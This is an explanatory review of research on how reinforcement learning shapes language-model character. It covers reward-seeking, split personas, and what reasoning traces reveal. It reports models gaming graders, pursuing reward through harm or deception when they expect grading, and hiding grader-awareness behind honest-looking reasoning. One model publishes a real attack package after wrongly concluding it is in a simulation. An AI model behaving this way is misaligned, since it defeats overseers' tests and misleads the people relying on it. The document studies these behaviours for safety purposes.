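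At the late checkpoint, honesty depended heavily on what the model predicted would earn reward. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern. Results were similar in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. In a coding-style test, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

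These results fit reward-seeking best and are hard to reconcile with the idea that training only selects a helpful character. The evidence is limited because the o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways. But every checkpoint was fine-tuned on the same kind of documents, so biases in the documents can't easily explain why the effect grew.

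Pretraining may still have supplied the concepts that a reward-seeking model uses. A commenter on the forum post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* pointed out that human writing is full of tests, examiners and students who work out what an examiner wants. Reinforcement learning could strengthen those concepts wherever they help to earn reward. A model that tries to please its grader might then be playing a role familiar from human writing, but that would hardly reassure someone relying on its promise.

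### Different characters in different settings

In *RL creates split personas*, Betley (2026) suggests a way to reconcile some of these findings. On this account, reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn reward in the current setting. The character includes values and also beliefs, such as that the present situation is only a simulation. The post has no new experiments, and Betley says the idea is far from proven.

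Under the proposed mechanism, rewarding a hack in a coding task strengthens both a general tendency to hack and a tendency to hack in similar situations. Suppose each rises by one unit. Ordinary alignment training in conversations then lowers the general tendency by one unit, along with the tendency to hack in conversations. The general tendency returns to its original level, but the model is now more likely to hack when coding and less likely to hack in conversation, so an auditor who only talked to it would conclude that training had made it safer.

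Betley gives the example of Claude Mythos 5 working on what it took to be a simulated hacking exercise. It noted that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if the internet it could see were real. It concluded that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for its connections, which were genuine. If training never rewards a model for concluding that a situation is real and stopping, the model may learn to find reasons to conclude that the situation isn't real.

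Results from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which a commenter quotes under the post, fit this account. Researchers trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of reward hacks from production. When the model would clearly be graded, it pursued reward even if that required harm or deception. When nothing suggested grading, or when an aligned model would have acted the same way, it appeared aligned. It showed no sign of classic emergent misalignment.

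A reward-seeker would also behave well when no grader is in sight, so these results don't distinguish between the two accounts. Betley argues that some context-dependent behaviour, such as learning to give one-word answers after the word "banana", makes little sense as an attempt to please a grader. But split personas don't readily explain why o3 reasoned more about graders as training continued. Betley tentatively suggests that "the grader would want this" serves as a general-purpose excuse, and gives this idea about a 30% chance of explaining what researchers have seen.

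The conditioning hypothesis allows a model's character to vary with context, because a prompt is evidence too. But this variation makes the hypothesis much less useful for safety. If each setting can select a different character, good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how the same model will behave during a long coding task.

### Does strong training produce something else?

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* proposes that the two views may both be right, with weak reinforcement learning selecting among personas and strong reinforcement learning going beyond them. In the post's example, a model has learned to predict a rude person, a polite one and a clever, honest one. Light training might favour the honest person, but heavy training would favour whatever behaviour earned the most reward, even if none of the three would do it.

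Some of the evidence fits this. Jose and Stastny saw a change of character after 24 steps, while Yudelson and Ivanov trained for more steps on more varied tasks and saw none. The o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to their grader as training continued. But these studies used different models, prompts and tasks. In Jose and Stastny's experiments with synthetic documents, misalignment stayed level after the models had learned to hack, with no sign that further training replaced the new character. MacDiarmid and colleagues found strong emergent misalignment in production environments, which counts against the idea that it occurs only in light or artificial training.

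A proper test would follow one model through a long training run and measure, at every stage, its character and how it responds to beliefs about the grader. The o3 study measured only the response to beliefs. It found a gradual trend over four checkpoints, which gives no reason to expect a sharp boundary between weak and strong training.

### What written reasoning shows

The main argument for the proposal is that heavy training can make a model's written reasoning less readable. The post argues that if training only chose between human-like characters, their reasoning should stay human-like. It gives no data, and strange text can have other causes. Near the end of their gpt-oss run, Yudelson and Ivanov saw random tokens in a small fraction of responses. They discarded that part of the run and suspected poorly chosen training settings, so the tokens look more like a malfunction than an unfamiliar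 way of thinking.

These experiments support Byrnes's reply that reasoning still looks heavily shaped by pretraining. Models that cheated wrote "let's cheat", and the late o3 checkpoint discussed in plain English how a grader would mark its work. Mythos 5's mistaken argument about the simulation resembles a person rationalising something they already want to do. The language in these cases is familiar even when the model isn't playing a villain. An OpenAI study, quoted in the discussion under *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no misaligned persona in a reward-seeking model's reasoning.

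Language that resembles the starting model's is weak evidence about what causes a trained model's behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, a KL penalty led models to hack the reward while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. The penalty favours text that the starting model would have written, including honest-looking reasoning, so the text stayed close to the prior even though the reward determined what the models did.

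A model's reasoning can also leave out important information. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader but never mentioned it. In Claude Fable 5, weakening these signals reduced some of the habits that graders reward. According to the system card, as quoted by a commenter on Højmark and colleagues' post, these were mostly habits of style and presentation, and the change didn't reveal any serious misbehaviour.

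### How far alignment training carries

Developers also need to know whether training for good behaviour carries over to situations they didn't anticipate. Kutasov and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* gives grounds for optimism. Besides using the documents and stories that reduced blackmail, they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

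Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. We would expect this if training produced narrow habits or split personas. It is a problem for any account in which a model reliably learns from good responses that the Assistant is good.

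The two assessments are compatible if some examples reveal much more about character than others. An honest model, a reward-seeker and a model with a narrow habit could all refuse to commit blackmail in a scenario that resembles their training, so a refusal there does little to change the odds between them. Thoughtful advice about someone else's dilemma may be more informative, because it gives reasons that apply elsewhere. But a reward-seeker could learn to write good advice too. Kutasov and colleagues' results don't show how their models would behave if they came to believe that the grader would reward worse behaviour.
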